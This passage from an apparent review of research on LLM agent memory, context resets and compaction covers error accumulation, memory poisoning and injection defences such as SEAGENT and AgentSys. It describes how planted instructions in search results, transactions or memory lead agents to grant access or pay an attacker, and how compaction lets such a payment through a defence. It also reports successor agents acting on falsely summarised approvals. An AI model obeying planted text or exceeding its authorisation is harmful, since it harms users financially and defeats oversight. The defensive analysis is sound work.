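| Rambling reasoning or a habit of style | 6 |
| A misused formula | 1 |

The categories add up to 103, one fewer than the reported total. More seriously, nobody measured the classifier's accuracy. The researchers read some of the flagged replies and confirmed that they were genuine, but this can't show how many cases the classifier missed. Its average confidence, between 0.74 and 0.77 for the three largest categories, doesn't measure how often it was right. The 92.5 per cent agreement with a human applies to a separate task, GPT-5's comparisons of quality. The conversations were ordinary chats, mostly in English, that the researchers had selected by length and topic.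 The 14 per cent is therefore a rough estimate for chats of this kind and can't simply be applied to agents that use tools over long sessions.

The researchers also tested whether the length of the history caused the errors. For the 96 replies in the three largest categories, they replaced the model's past replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The classifier flagged none of the new answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of past replies matters more than their length. The result is weaker support for this conclusion than it first appears, because a model can't repeat an earlier claim that is no longer in its context. Some of the errors might also have disappeared on a second attempt with the original history.

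### Agents that copy their stored work

Many agents also save examples of their own work for later sessions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions from patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. After each task, the agent could store the request with its own output. For a new task, it retrieved one to four of the most similar past requests and used them as examples.

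Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but when the stored output is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the agent then stores the new result, later tasks have two bad examples to draw on.

The researchers compared four rules for what to store, using the same starting examples for each.

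| Rule | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what an LLM approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what matches the correct answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding examples to the agent's memory was very useful unless they included bad ones, which made it harmful. Storing every example was never better than adding none. The patient-records agent got 13.0 per cent of its tasks right when it stored everything, ending with 2,411 examples. It got 38.9 per cent right with 1,012 examples that had passed the strictest check.

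Xiong and colleagues tested whether errors accumulated by rerunning the driving agent with the same retrieved examples, but with correct outputs in place of the agent's own. The original agent did worse than this corrected version from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the LLM's approval. It narrowed under the strictest rule, and after about 2,000 tasks the original agent did slightly better than the corrected one.

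The strictest rule simulates a careful human reviewer, which few deployed agents have for every task. Approval by an LLM is easier to obtain but less reliable. It almost doubled accuracy on patient records, but the driving agent performed worse with it than when it stored nothing new. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old and fairly weak, though the patterns were similar with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

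Some stored examples were poor guides even though they closely resembled the new request. Deleting examples that had repeatedly led to bad results raised accuracy on patient records from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent when the bad results were identified using the correct answers. When an LLM identified them instead, the same rule cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent.

### When text from outside becomes the agent's own lesson

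An agent can also turn something it read into a lesson and later treat that lesson as its own experience. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdMem*, describe how this happens in a memory system they built. Before each action, the agent states what it expects to happen. A second instance of the model, the critic, compares the outcome with that expectation, marks the action as a success or a failure, and writes a lesson that includes a better alternative. When the agent later meets a similar situation, the system retrieves the lesson for the agent to consider before acting.

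The critic reads the outcome as text from the environment, such as a web page or a tool's reply. Suppose a shop's search page breaks for an hour and returns no results for blue shoes. The critic might write a lesson that the shop doesn't sell them. A week later the search works again, but the agent goes elsewhere because the lesson looks like its own experience. Wang and colleagues call this route self-authored, since the agent writes the entry itself and nobody has to trust an outside document. They raise it as a security concern and ran no attacks to test it, but a genuine error message can enter memory the same way. Each lesson keeps a record of the situation and action it came from, so a person who suspects it can trace it.

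The critic's judgement is another source of error. Ding and colleagues describe a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent that judges its own work stores experiences that are consistent with one another but wrong. AdMem reduces this risk by setting the expectation before the outcome is known, but a model still decides whether the outcome met that expectation.

AdMem can lower its opinion of a bad lesson. It ranks lessons by the following score:

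score = v × s

Here v is the lesson's estimated usefulness, from 0 to 1, and s is the similarity between the current situation and the one in which the critic wrote the lesson. New lessons start with v = 1, the highest possible value, so that the agent will try them. After a failed action, every lesson retrieved for that action loses this much usefulness:

0.001 × s ÷ (1 − v × s)

For a new lesson with a similarity of 0.9, the first failure lowers v from 1 to 0.991. At that similarity, halving v would take about 180 failures in a row. A wrong lesson can therefore keep being retrieved for a long time unless better ones outrank it. The system applies the penalty whether or not the agent followed the lesson.

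Even so, AdMem did well overall. Wang and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 707 tasks in eight domains, including household chores, text games, planning puzzles and online shopping. They compared it with an agent that kept nothing between tasks and with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which extracts reusable procedures from past successes and never removes them.

| Memory between tasks | Tasks solved | Share |
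|---|---|---|
| None | 388 | 54.9% |
| AWM | 312 | 44.1% |
| AdMem | 441 | 62.4% |

AWM did worse than no memory in seven of the eight domains. It did better only on the planning puzzles, which share a set of actions, so a procedure from one puzzle can apply to another. The agent solved 33.3 per cent of these puzzles with no memory, 43.3 per cent with AWM and 76.7 per cent with AdMem. In the shopping domain, where each task concerned a different product, AdMem did no better than no memory. The agent solved 104 tasks with AdMem and 106 without memory.

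The stored lessons were not enough on their own. On 20 text games, Wang and colleagues removed AdMem's planning tools and its management of the current context but kept the lessons. The agent then solved 4, 5 and 6 games in three successive passes, while the agent with no memory solved 8 in its single pass. The complete system solved 9, 10 and 12. These numbers are small, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. They also did not separate the effect of scoring lessons from the effect of deleting them.

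### What compaction can lose

Compaction creates a different problem because the summary replaces the material that could have exposed an error. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to change the payments table before Friday, and the agent later says that some timeouts are probably due to the cache. When the session outgrows the context window, the model writes in its summary that the database migration is half finished and that the cache causes the timeouts. The summary omits the instruction about Friday and the word "probably", so the agent may change the table on Wednesday and spend an hour repairing a cache that works.

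Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. They also cite work showing that storing memory as plain text loses the source of its facts. After compaction, the agent may not be able to distinguish what the user told it from what it guessed.

This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that one-sentence summaries often worked better than full replies. They summarised only the model's replies and left every user message intact, so their summaries could not lose an instruction like the one about Friday. Their result supports shortening what the model wrote, but it doesn't show that a system can safely rewrite the whole conversation.

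Repeated rewriting makes the losses worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied stored lessons rather than summaries of a live session, but the two operations are similar: a model replaces a text with a shorter version and then works from that version. They took 19 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it turn them into lessons. When it wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy had fallen to 52.6 per cent by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 54 per cent as the share it failed.)

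The solutions were correct throughout, so the errors came from the rewriting. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen puzzles the model had already solved. In a larger, fairer test of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs fell from 58.5 per cent with no memory to 55.1 per cent after one round of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten rounds.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model sometimes merged lessons from unrelated kinds of problem, and sometimes removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. The second error resembles the lost instruction about Friday, because a rule for one case becomes a rule for every case. When the examples were too similar, the lessons fitted little else.

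### When more memory helps and when it hurts

Memory often helps at first. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its own notes, including revising and deleting them, and tested it with four recent models on a long series of puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
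| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. The best scores somewhat exaggerate both the rise and the fall, because the researchers picked them afterwards from results that vary by chance. The final scores don't have this problem. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, GLM 5.2 returned to its starting score, and the other two finished below their scores without memory.

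The form in which an agent stores its experience also matters. AWM draws procedures from past examples. On WebShop, an online shopping test, it scored 0.64 with 8 examples and 0.20 with 128, no better than with no memory. Records of the original attempts stayed useful as their number grew. On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, logs of past work raised the completion rate from 66 to 73 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and from 14 to 23 per cent for GPT-5-Mini. Lessons drawn from past work sometimes did better than logs, but not reliably. ACE, a system that maintains a growing set of strategies, raised Qwen3.5-27B to 76 per cent when it had the correct answers, but lowered GPT-5-Mini to 10 per cent.

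When agents could choose, they mostly kept the original records, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to turn every record into a lesson. But *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that agents tend to follow successful past attempts closely, so even a corrected record can cause errors when the new situation differs slightly. A general lesson is meant to avoid this by leaving out the details of the original case. Original records also grow without limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to summarize them in some form.

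One possible compromise is to condense only what the agent has stopped using. *Use and Disuse* (2026) introduces Hippocam, an agent whose older experience becomes more abstract over time, with unused material losing detail fastest. Its developers report strong results on memory and learning, which suggests that condensing old experience need not be harmful. However, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured gradual damage, so it is important to test such a system over hundreds of updates.

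A larger store is most likely to help when new tasks share an underlying structure with old ones and when what to keep is decided by something other than the agent's own opinion. The planning puzzles met the first condition, and the strictest rule in Xiong and colleagues' tests met the second. A coding agent can often meet both, because it returns to the same project and can run the project's tests before saving a solution. A personal assistant that infers a user's preferences from a few conversations usually has no such test, and may not discover that a note is wrong until the user complains.

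## What a reset clears and what survives it

Discarding the context can keep old mistakes and planted instructions out of new work, but how well this works depends on when the system does it and what it keeps elsewhere. SEAGENT's defence relies on both the context and a record of where information has travelled, and Ji and colleagues chose to clear the two together at the end of every round.

### The information-flow graph and its rules

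The record is an information-flow graph showing which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Each round begins with a user, an agent and an arrow from the user to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, SEAGENT adds the call to the graph with an arrow from the agent, then adds an arrow back when the tool returns a result. Retrieving a passage from a database adds an arrow from the database to the agent. A message between two agents adds an arrow from the sender to the recipient.

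The developer also labels every tool in advance. These labels record where the tool works (on the local computer, an outside service or a physical device), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how much harm it could do. Two more labels describe the tool's output. One records whether the output may contain personal data, and the other marks it "unfiltered" if it may contain hostile text that nobody has checked for.

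A rule combines a path through the graph with conditions on the labels. The main rule against indirect prompt injection blocks any path of this form:

external tool with unfiltered output → … → tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity

SEAGENT checks the graph before each tool call and permits the call unless a rule forbids it. An agent that has just searched the web, for example, can't unlock the front door in the same round.

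The rule applies regardless of what the search returned. Everything an agent reads and does connects through the same point in the graph, so a harmless page triggers the same block as a hostile one. In testing, SEAGENT stopped agents that had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The longer the graph lasts, the more legitimate actions it will block in this way.

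### Clearing the context, the graph or both

| Agent's context | Graph | What happens in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Old searches cause false alarms |
| Kept | Cleared | A delayed instruction can act unnoticed |
| Cleared | Kept | Old searches still cause false alarms |
| Cleared | Cleared | Neither error occurs, but the agent loses continuity |

Suppose a user runs a web search in one round and asks for a photo in a later one. If SEAGENT keeps both the context and the graph, the graph still contains the arrow from the search to the agent. Using the camera adds an arrow from the agent to a high-sensitivity tool, which completes the forbidden path, and SEAGENT reports an attack. The graph is accurate in a sense, because the search results are still in the context and could influence the agent. But every later sensitive action would also complete a forbidden path, so one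 harmless search would block them all for the rest of the session.

Clearing only the graph stops these alarms but leaves the content the graph was tracking. In Ji and colleagues' example, a search returns a planted instruction to grant location access at the next request. The agent doesn't act on it in that round, and SEAGENT then clears the graph. The user's next request doesn't require a lookup, so the new graph contains only the user and the agent. If the agent now follows the old instruction, the graph shows a path from the user to the agent to the location setting. This looks like something the user asked for, and no rule matches.

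Their argument rests on those two cases. We can only infer from how the rule works what would happen if SEAGENT cleared just the context. The search results could no longer influence the model directly, but the arrow from the search would remain. The photo request would set off the same alarm as before, because of text the model can no longer read. The old arrow would be useful only if the agent had saved something from the search and read it back later, and the arrow alone doesn't show whether that happened.

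When SEAGENT clears both, the photo request goes through and the delayed instruction is no longer in the context. But a user who has just asked for a list of hotels can't then say "book the second one", because the next round starts without the list. SEAGENT's SEMemory component can reduce this loss by restoring selected history along with its arrows.

### Resets after a session or a compaction

Keeping the context for a whole session, as Claude Code does, is more convenient for the user, but the delayed location instruction could stay in the context until the session ends. A session reset also gives little protection to someone who runs every task in one long chat.

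Compaction is the weakest of the three resets because it is meant to carry content forward, and its summary can repeat planted claims. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the model's summary as a user message. Text from a document can therefore appear to be the user's own words.

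Compaction can undermine defences that treat the user's words as the source of authority. Progent, for example, uses the user's request to determine which actions to permit. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. Compaction then produces a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When Progent next derives its permissions, it treats the summary as the user's request and allows the payment.

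The researchers configured Progent to derive new permissions for each request, whereas its own integrations derive them once per session. They made this change because the agent completed 12 per cent of later tasks when permissions were fixed at the start, compared with 68 per cent when Progent updated them.

Compaction can also add false permissions without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, had agents summarise their own work, then started a successor with only the system prompt and the summary. In one case, a colleague approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary listed the change as conditionally approved. The successor took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs with false approvals of this kind. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, the number fell to 7. Chu chose this comparison after seeing the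 data, and in a later set of 48 runs the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11.

False approvals were rare in these tests, which used small models on artificial tasks. They appeared in 0.1 per cent of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3 per cent by gpt-oss-20b. Invented restrictions, such as a claim that a permitted action needed approval, appeared in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent respectively. Two separate instances of one Claude model confirmed the errors, but they read only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. The planned test found no significant effect of invented restrictions on the successor's behaviour.

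Some of the invented restrictions came from the system prompt, which comes back after every reset, so a vague sentence in it can cause the same mistake each time. The agents' prompt contained the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one that explained where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent on new tasks.

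### What can go wrong before the reset

A hostile page that an agent reads in its first tool call can influence later calls in the same round, and a reset at the end of the round comes too late to prevent this. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AgentSys* on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions.

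Wen and colleagues examined tasks that needed four tool calls, using an agent with no defence. Attacks succeeded in 60.53 per cent of cases when the planted text first appeared in the result of the first call, 15.38 per cent when it appeared in the second, 5.88 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. In three-call tasks, the rates were 40.26, 35.00 and 0 per cent. They attribute the difference to repeated exposure, since text that appears early can influence more of the agent's decisions. However, each attack counts towards only one position, so the rates come from different cases and position may not be the only cause.

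SEAGENT covers this period with its blocking rules. Wen and colleagues instead try to keep the hostile page out of the main context altogether.

### A separate context for each subtask

AgentSys gives every tool call a separate, short-lived context. Before the main agent calls a tool, it specifies the fields it needs and their types, such as a list of colleagues with a name and an email address for each. The tool's raw output goes to a worker, a separate instance of the model that has neither the conversation nor the user's request. The worker extracts the fields and returns them as structured data (JSON). The system then discards the worker's context. Because the main agent chooses the fields before it has seen the output, a hostile page can't make it request more.

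A worker may need further tools to find the information, and each of those calls gets its own worker. If a worker's call could change something, such as sending an email, another model called the validator decides whether the call fits the user's request. The validator reads the request and a list of the tool calls so far, but no tool output. If it rejects the call, a sanitiser (also a language model) goes through the worker's material and deletes anything that resembles an instruction. The worker then tries again, up to a fixed limit.

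Wen and colleagues tested the parts separately on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Validator and sanitiser, one shared context | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Separate contexts only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Complete system | 0.78% | 64.36% |

Separate contexts improved security more than the validator and sanitiser did together, but on their own they made the agent worse at ordinary work. The complete system recovered that loss and scored less than one percentage point above the undefended agent, a difference too small to count as an improvement on a benchmark with only 97 user tasks. The complete system also used about four times as many tokens.

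The returned fields are the main weakness. A field for a person's name can hold any text, including an instruction. The main agent also accepts any valid JSON object and doesn't enforce the exact fields it requested. Wen and colleagues wrote an attack that tells the worker to add a field, which raised the attack success rate from 0.78 to 1.43 per cent. An automated attack that refined its wording over repeated attempts reached 2.06 per cent overall and 6.94 per cent on the banking tasks.

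A false value in a field that the agent did ask for may be harder to stop, because it doesn't require any instruction to the main agent. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on CaMeL, another system that keeps outside text away from the planning model. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID in a recent message. Text planted in the message substituted the attacker's ID, so the agent gave the attacker access even though it followed the correct plan.

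### What stays in storage

| Reset | What it discards | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| After each round | The round's conversation and tool results | All stored state |
| After each session | The conversation from every round in the session | All stored state |
| Compaction | Most of the transcript | The summary and all stored state |
| Separate context for a subtask | The tool's raw output and the worker's reasoning | The returned fields, the main conversation and all stored state |

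Stored state includes memory files, databases, workspace files and anything the agent has changed through its tools, such as a calendar entry or a sharing permission. None of these resets undoes changes to this state, and the agent may read them back into its empty context in the next round. Attacks in Xie and colleagues' tests succeeded this way 41.9 per cent of the time, even with the whole conversation discarded.

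*MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions, describes an agent that reads a note with a planted instruction and stores the instruction in memory. The instruction stays in memory even after the note is removed. In a later session, the user asks for a routine expense summary, and the agent names a company called Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The rest of the summary is what the user asked for, so the user may not notice.

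Workspace files can carry content forward in the same way. Fei and colleagues point out that if an agent can edit a project's instruction file, the harness may load its edits as a user message in the next session. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to carry information forward in files deliberately. The tasks are too long for one context, so the agent writes a short continuation file before each context is replaced and reads it afterwards to resume work. Training also made the agents use other files as memory more often. The share of episodes in which an agent voluntarily saved something, retrieved it and used it rose from 8.0 to 20.9 per cent. These experiments had no attacker, but an agent that is better at preserving useful findings across a reset has more opportunities to preserve a planted one.

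SEAGENT's rules don't fully solve this problem either. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page and copies a false claim into a local project file. SEAGENT allows this if the tool that writes the file has a low-sensitivity label. The reset clears the page and the graph, but in the next round the agent opens the file and acts on the claim. The main rule requires an external source, and SEAGENT's labelling criteria class a tool that reads local files as local, so the rule doesn't match. This is an inference from the published rules and labels, not an attack that Ji and colleagues reported. A developer could add a stricter rule for local files, but the labels belong to tools and don't change while the agent runs, so the rule would treat every file the tool opens the same way, whatever its origin.

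*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026), a study of attacks that unfold over several sessions, similarly concludes that isolating conversations leaves memory and shared files open as channels between them. For sensitive tasks, it recommends sandboxes that restrict every channel crossing the boundary, though nobody has yet measured how well this would work or how much less useful it would make the agent.

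A more thorough reset would restore storage as well, as Xie and colleagues did between test cases. Outside a laboratory, this would delete notes and files that the user wants to keep, and it couldn't recall messages the agent had already sent. If the agent has emailed a supplier the wrong bank details, the supplier's reply may quote them, and in a later round the agent would read them in a message from a contact the user trusts.

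## What resetting costs in usefulness, tokens and time

An agent that starts every round with an empty context has to recover any earlier information the new request depends on. It can ask the user again, repeat the work, or search stored history and risk missing something. An agent that keeps its history avoids this, but it rereads that history at every model call, which adds to the token cost.

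### SEAGENT's results with history restored

Ji and colleagues compared SEAGENT with an agent that keeps its raw history. They switched on SEMemory, which selects earlier messages and tool results and restores them after each reset.

Their first benchmark, API-Bank, has 214 tasks and 52 tools, for jobs such as registering an appointment. Each task gives the agent a conversation up to its last turn, and the agent has to produce the next tool call. The researchers stored the whole conversation in SEMemory, so SEAGENT had to pick out the information that the other agent could read directly.

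| Tools needed | Correct, raw history | Correct, SEAGENT | Tokens, raw history | Tokens, SEAGENT | Time, raw history | Time, SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% | 3,559 | 4,811 | 1.83 s | 5.79 s |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% | 3,652 | 4,917 | 1.83 s | 5.62 s |
| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% | 3,785 | 5,026 | 1.97 s | 3.12 s |

Average correctness was 68.29 per cent for SEAGENT and 72.97 per cent for the agent with raw history. Ji and colleagues call the difference modest, but on two-tool tasks SEAGENT scored 24 percentage points lower. They don't say how they weighted the three task groups in the average.

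In another test, the researchers merged each conversation into a single request and switched SEMemory off, so there was no history to restore. On two-tool tasks, SEAGENT then scored 71.34 per cent and the undefended agent 79.27 per cent, a gap of only 8 points. The gap was larger with SEMemory on, which suggests that SEMemory sometimes left out a result that the next call needed. But if so, tasks with three or more tools should have suffered too, and SEAGENT did 11 points better on those. The researchers don't explain the pattern, and some of it may be chance.

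SEAGENT used about 1,250 more tokens in every row of the table. Selecting history takes an extra model call with its own long instructions, and API-Bank's conversations are too short for a smaller context to save as many tokens as that call adds.

The second test used the AWS benchmark, in which several agents work together on a user's request. The travel tasks involve nine agents and the mortgage tasks five, and any agent can message any other.

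| | Travel, raw history | Travel, SEAGENT | Mortgage, raw history | Mortgage, SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 4,711 | 3,181 | 5,199 | 3,172 |
| Overall goal success | 71.97% | 74.24% | 52.46% | 63.11% |
| User's needs met | 72.73% | 78.79% | 50.00% | 62.07% |
| Tools used correctly | 72.31% | 69.70% | 54.69% | 64.06% |
| User requests per task | 2.67 | 3.13 | 2.47 | 2.73 |
| Time per task | 45.85 s | 44.38 s | 29.68 s | 33.99 s |

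Here SEAGENT used 32 per cent fewer tokens on the travel tasks and 39 per cent fewer on the mortgage tasks, and overall success rose in both. Users had to make slightly more requests because the agents had lost their earlier context. Mortgage tasks also took about 15 per cent longer.

These results are less reliable than those from API-Bank. Each scenario has only 30 tasks. A language model played the user, another invented the tools' replies, and a third judged whether the agents had met a list of goals. The success rates appear to be percentages of individual goals, since 71.97 per cent of 30 tasks isn't a whole number. The travel rates fit 95 and 98 goals out of 132, so the improvement may be three goals.

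Ji and colleagues also left policy enforcement off, because the simulated tools lacked the details needed to label them. The figures therefore include the effects of resetting and recalling history but not those of blocked actions. The baseline had no memory module, so the savings don't show that SEMemory is better than other ways of shortening the history.

### Why retained history grows expensive

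Providers charge for every token a model reads, including tokens it has read before. Suppose each round adds L tokens to the conversation and, for simplicity, needs one model call. The first round reads L tokens, the second 2L and the nth nL. Over n rounds, the agent reads:

L + 2L + … + nL = L × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

The total grows with the square of the number of rounds. With L = 1,000, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten rounds and 210,000 over twenty, nearly four times as many.

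If the agent resets after every round, then in each round it reads L new tokens, R tokens of recalled history and O tokens of overhead for selecting that history. Over n rounds, the total is n × (L + R + O), which grows in proportion to n. For example, with L = 1,000, R = 2,000 and O = 1,250 (roughly SEMemory's overhead on API-Bank), the agent reads 4,250 tokens per round.

| Rounds completed | Total read with history kept | Total read with resets |
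|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,250 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 21,250 |
| 7 | 28,000 | 29,750 |
| 8 | 36,000 | 34,000 |
| 20 | 210,000 | 85,000 |

From the fifth round onwards, a round with a reset uses fewer tokens than a round without one, but the savings don't make up for the extra tokens used in earlier rounds until the eighth. These invented numbers slightly overstate the tokens that resetting uses, because they include 2,000 recalled tokens before that much history exists. Real overhead also varies. In the AWS travel tasks, which averaged 3.13 user requests each, 1,250 tokens per request would come to about 3,900 per task, more than the 3,181 that SEAGENT used.

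### How prompt caching and retrieval change the sum

With prompt caching, a provider saves its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price with OpenAI's GPT-5 models and across Anthropic's Claude models.

An agent that keeps its history benefits greatly, because each prompt begins with the previous one. It pays full price for the L new tokens and a tenth for everything older. The total, measured in full-price tokens, becomes:

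L × n + 0.1 × L × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

The cost still grows with the square of n, but much more slowly. An agent that resets benefits less from caching because the history it recalls changes each round. If all 4,250 tokens are billed at full price, resetting becomes cheaper from round 67 instead of round 8. If the 1,250 overhead tokens are identical each time and are also cached, resetting becomes cheaper from round 45.

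Some discounts are larger. The DeepSeek prices that Zhang and colleagues used for *Memorix* were $0.006 per million cached input tokens and $0.30 per million uncached input tokens, a ratio of one to fifty. At that ratio, the crossover in the example moves to round 327, when the conversation would contain 327,000 tokens and might no longer fit in the context window.

The caching discount applies only if the start of the prompt is unchanged and the next request arrives before the saved computation expires. Someone who returns to a conversation the next morning may pay full price for the whole history. Caching also has no effect on pollution. The model's output still depends on the cached text, so an old mistake or planted instruction can do just as much harm as it would without caching.

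Retrieval can increase the number of tokens that resetting uses. Ji and colleagues treat SEMemory's overhead as fixed, so that it matters less as the conversation gets longer. In their published design, however, the model that selects history receives all of the stored history with each new request, so its input also grows every round. If the agent makes only one model call in a round, resetting saves no tokens, because the selecting model reads the old history once, as the agent would have done, and the agent then reads the selection as well. With the example's figures, resetting would use 3,250 more tokens per round, however long the conversation lasted.

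Resetting saves tokens when a round has many model calls, because the selecting model reads the full history once and every later call in the round uses the shorter selection. With five calls per round, each reading all 1,000 new tokens, resetting uses fewer tokens from round 7 onward, even counting the selecting model's reading. This may explain why SEAGENT saved tokens on the AWS tasks, where agents pass work to one another, but used more on API-Bank.

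### Extracted facts compared with the full history

A system can avoid rereading everything by extracting facts once and searching them later. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested this with Mem0. A small model, GPT-5-nano, turned each conversation into short facts, and a search returned the 20 that best matched each question. GPT-5-mini then answered using those facts. For comparison, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-OSS-120B each answered the same questions with the full conversation in context.

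The evaluation used LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which contain questions about details from long conversations, and PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers stay consistent with a user's habits and preferences.

| Benchmark | Average history, in tokens | Extracted facts | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 15,966 | 57.68% | 92.85% | 81.69% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 | 62.48% | 69.75% | 60.50% |
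| LongMemEval | 101,601 | 49.00% | 82.40% | 48.20% |

GPT-5-mini scored 35 points lower on LoCoMo and 33 lower on LongMemEval when extracted facts replaced the conversation, but only 7 lower on PersonaMem v2. Stable preferences are easier to store as separate facts than dates and passing remarks are.

In one LongMemEval question, a user asked how many days had passed between visits to two museums. Mem0 had stored the user's interest in art-themed day trips but not the dates, and the system answered zero instead of seven. In another question, the user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the stored number was still two. GPT-5-mini answered both questions correctly when it had the full conversation.

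The full history helps only if the model can use it. On LongMemEval, GPT-OSS-120B with about 100,000 tokens of conversation did no better than GPT-5-mini with about a page of facts.

Extracting the facts from an average LongMemEval conversation cost $0.0435, more than the $0.0265 it cost to have GPT-5-mini read the whole conversation and answer one question. Each later question cost about $0.0013 with the extracted facts and $0.0036 with the full history, even with the 90 per cent caching discount.

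| Questions asked | Extracted facts | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

The memory system became cheaper at the tenth question and was 26 per cent cheaper by the twentieth. The break-even point was 13 questions for shorter histories of 30,000 tokens and nine for histories of 200,000 or 500,000 tokens.

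These totals count wrong answers as well as right ones. Dividing the costs by accuracy on LongMemEval gives about 0.71 cents per correct answer after 20 questions with extracted facts, and 0.57 cents with the full history. The memory system would not become cheaper per correct answer until about the 37th question. Even then, it would get half the answers wrong, which may be unacceptable at any price.

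The cost comparison also assumes that the history stays the same length while the user asks questions. In a continuing conversation, the full history would grow and the memory system would have to extract new facts, so both would cost more. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit did not test this or include the cost of running the database. They point out that other memory designs might lose less.

Some evidence for this last point comes from *Memori* (Borro, Macarini and colleagues, 2026), which describes a product that stores short factual statements and links each one to a summary of the conversation it came from. On LoCoMo, the product answered 81.95 per cent of questions correctly with an average of 1,294 tokens of retrieved text. The full history, at 26,031 tokens, gave 87.52 per cent. This gap of less than 6 points is much smaller than the one for Mem0.

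The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and Borro and colleagues excluded one category of questions. They work for the company that makes Memori, copied the results for the full history from another paper, and did not count the resources used to build the memory. Memori fell further behind the full history on questions about time, scoring 80.37 per cent against 92.70 per cent.

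### What earlier experience adds in Forage V2

Conversation benchmarks measure whether an agent can answer questions about the past, but for an agent at work, it matters more whether earlier experience makes the next job easier. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested this with a system for open-ended collection tasks, in which nobody knows beforehand how many items there are to find.

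Forage V2 uses two agents. The Evaluator estimates how many items exist and writes a script to measure progress, while the Planner writes scripts to collect them. Neither can see the other's code. They work in cycles until the Evaluator decides the collection is complete or the run reaches eight cycles. Afterwards, each agent writes lessons for future runs.

The main task was to collect the specifications of every NVIDIA desktop graphics card released between 1990 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 completed six runs and built up 54 lessons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, then completed six runs without notes and six that started with Opus's notes.

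| Average over six runs | Opus, building up notes | Sonnet, no notes | Sonnet, with notes from Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items found, as a share of the estimated total | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Cycles | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Cost per run | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |

The notes saved Sonnet from repeating failed attempts. They included warnings that one large website blocked automated access and that the columns in Wikipedia's tables varied between generations of cards. Without the notes, Sonnet parsed those tables incorrectly and spent several cycles repairing the results. In one run, the script reported 89 per cent coverage, but the Evaluator put the true figure at 33.9 per cent after finding that most records had a date in place of the product's name.

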